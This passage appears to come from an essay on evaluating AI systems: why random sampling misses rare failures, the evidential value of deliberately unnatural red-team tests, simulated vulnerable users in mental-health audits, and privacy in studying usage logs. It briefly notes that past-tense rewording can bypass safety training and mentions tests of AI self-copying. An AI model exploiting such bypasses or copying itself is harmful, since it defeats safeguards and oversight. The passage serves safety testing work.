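Some failures are too rare to find reliably by random sampling. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a tester would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. Yet a product with a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. Stratified sampling can help, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but only if the tester can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

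Old conversations also can't cover abilities or tools that nobody has used yet. If a new model can make payments and the previous one couldn't, no past conversation will show what happens when a payment goes wrong. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even reweighting would not solve this.

The way people use a product can change quickly even without an obvious new feature. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to their projects rose from under 20% in February to over 50% within eight months. A sample from February would therefore have understated how often developers later left nearly all the coding to the agent. Studies of how people work with AI can also go out of date, and *Principles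 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one version of a model may not carry over to the next.

### The case for deliberately unnatural tests

It often makes sense to test for rare and severe harms with inputs that few users would send. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that test scores don't reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that testing before release can't anticipate every kind of failure. One of its examples is that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. A tester who used only typical requests might never discover this weakness.

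In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose the tester thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. If the model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. The test is much more informative about common failures. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 passes in a row would make the odds of the higher rate ten times lower.

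A single attempt at a well-designed attack can provide more evidence than a single ordinary prompt. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a test of ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both models, its failure provides no evidence about which one is being tested.

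These success rates are illustrative. Real rates are hard to measure because the tester needs some models already known to be dangerous and others known to be acceptable. The calculation still shows why a few difficult tests can be more useful than thousands of easy ones, if the difficult tests distinguish dangerous from acceptable models.

Such tests are useful in mental health, for example. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. The simulated user stayed in character while trying to draw an unsafe reply from the chatbot. Running each combination three times with each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations.

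Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. It was significantly less common with simulated users who had the same aims but no vulnerability. Without this control, the results might only have shown that the chatbots respond badly to pressure. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on people in a manic episode, and collecting examples from production traffic would mean waiting for people to be harmed.

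The conversations were also fairly realistic, with clinicians rating them 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and judging only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. But the conversations were deliberately unrepresentative. Each vulnerability made up a fifth of the set, and every simulated user was designed to cause a failure. The results can therefore help identify dangerous situations and the chatbots that handle them better, but can't be used to estimate how many real users will receive a harmful reply.

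*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes between whether a test measures the intended property, whether its setting resembles deployment, and which claims its results support. A stress test whose setting bears little resemblance to deployment can still support a narrower claim, such as that a chatbot can encourage a manic user's plan to spend their savings.

An artificial test still has to include the essential parts of the danger it is meant to assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) proposes a rubric for judging such tests. Under this rubric, a test of whether an AI can copy itself to other computers provides inadequate evidence if it checks each step separately but never the whole process. Other criteria include whether the results hold up when the setup varies and whether the testers checked for effects of evaluation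 awareness.

### Privacy, consent and access for outsiders

A neuroscientist can publish every natural sound used in an experiment, but real chats are harder to publish because people tell chatbots about their health, families and employers. Eloundou and colleagues protected users by removing personal details from the chats and having a language model compare the replies, so fewer people had to read them. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from public datasets.

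These precautions have drawbacks. The human raters' judgments matched the language model's well on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones, so using a model to read the chats can make some results less reliable. Removing personal details can also change how a model responds, as OpenAI suspected in its replay for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't check the results on the same private chats, although they can copy the method.

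Asking for consent avoids some of these problems, but the people who agree may not be typical. Developers in SWE-chat had to install a logging tool and make their records public, so Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. Sessions that a developer abandoned may also be missing. The recorded sessions averaged 73 out of 100 for success. If missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the true average would be about 59.

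For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) instead collected logs that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already displays on public projects. The dataset covers 635,886 runs of coding agents on 40,565 projects. It includes failed runs, and developers did not have to opt in, which largely removes the bias towards successful work. The logs were already public, but some developers may not have expected their requests to become research data. Richards and colleagues limited the user records to login names, ID numbers and account creation dates, but the logs still contain the full requests.

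AgentLogs is also far from representative of all coding work. It contains no private projects, and 98.8% of the recorded agent jobs used GitHub's own Copilot agent. The model is unknown for a quarter of the runs. Outsiders can depend less on one source by combining several. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from two logging tools, but all of them come from developers who put their sessions online.

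Public coding logs can't replace private conversations about health or relationships. To study those conversations, an outside evaluator could write the graders and register a forecast, and the company could run the graders on its own traffic and return only the totals. This would keep the conversations private, but the evaluator would have to trust the company to draw the sample fairly, unless an auditor with access to the records could check how it was drawn.
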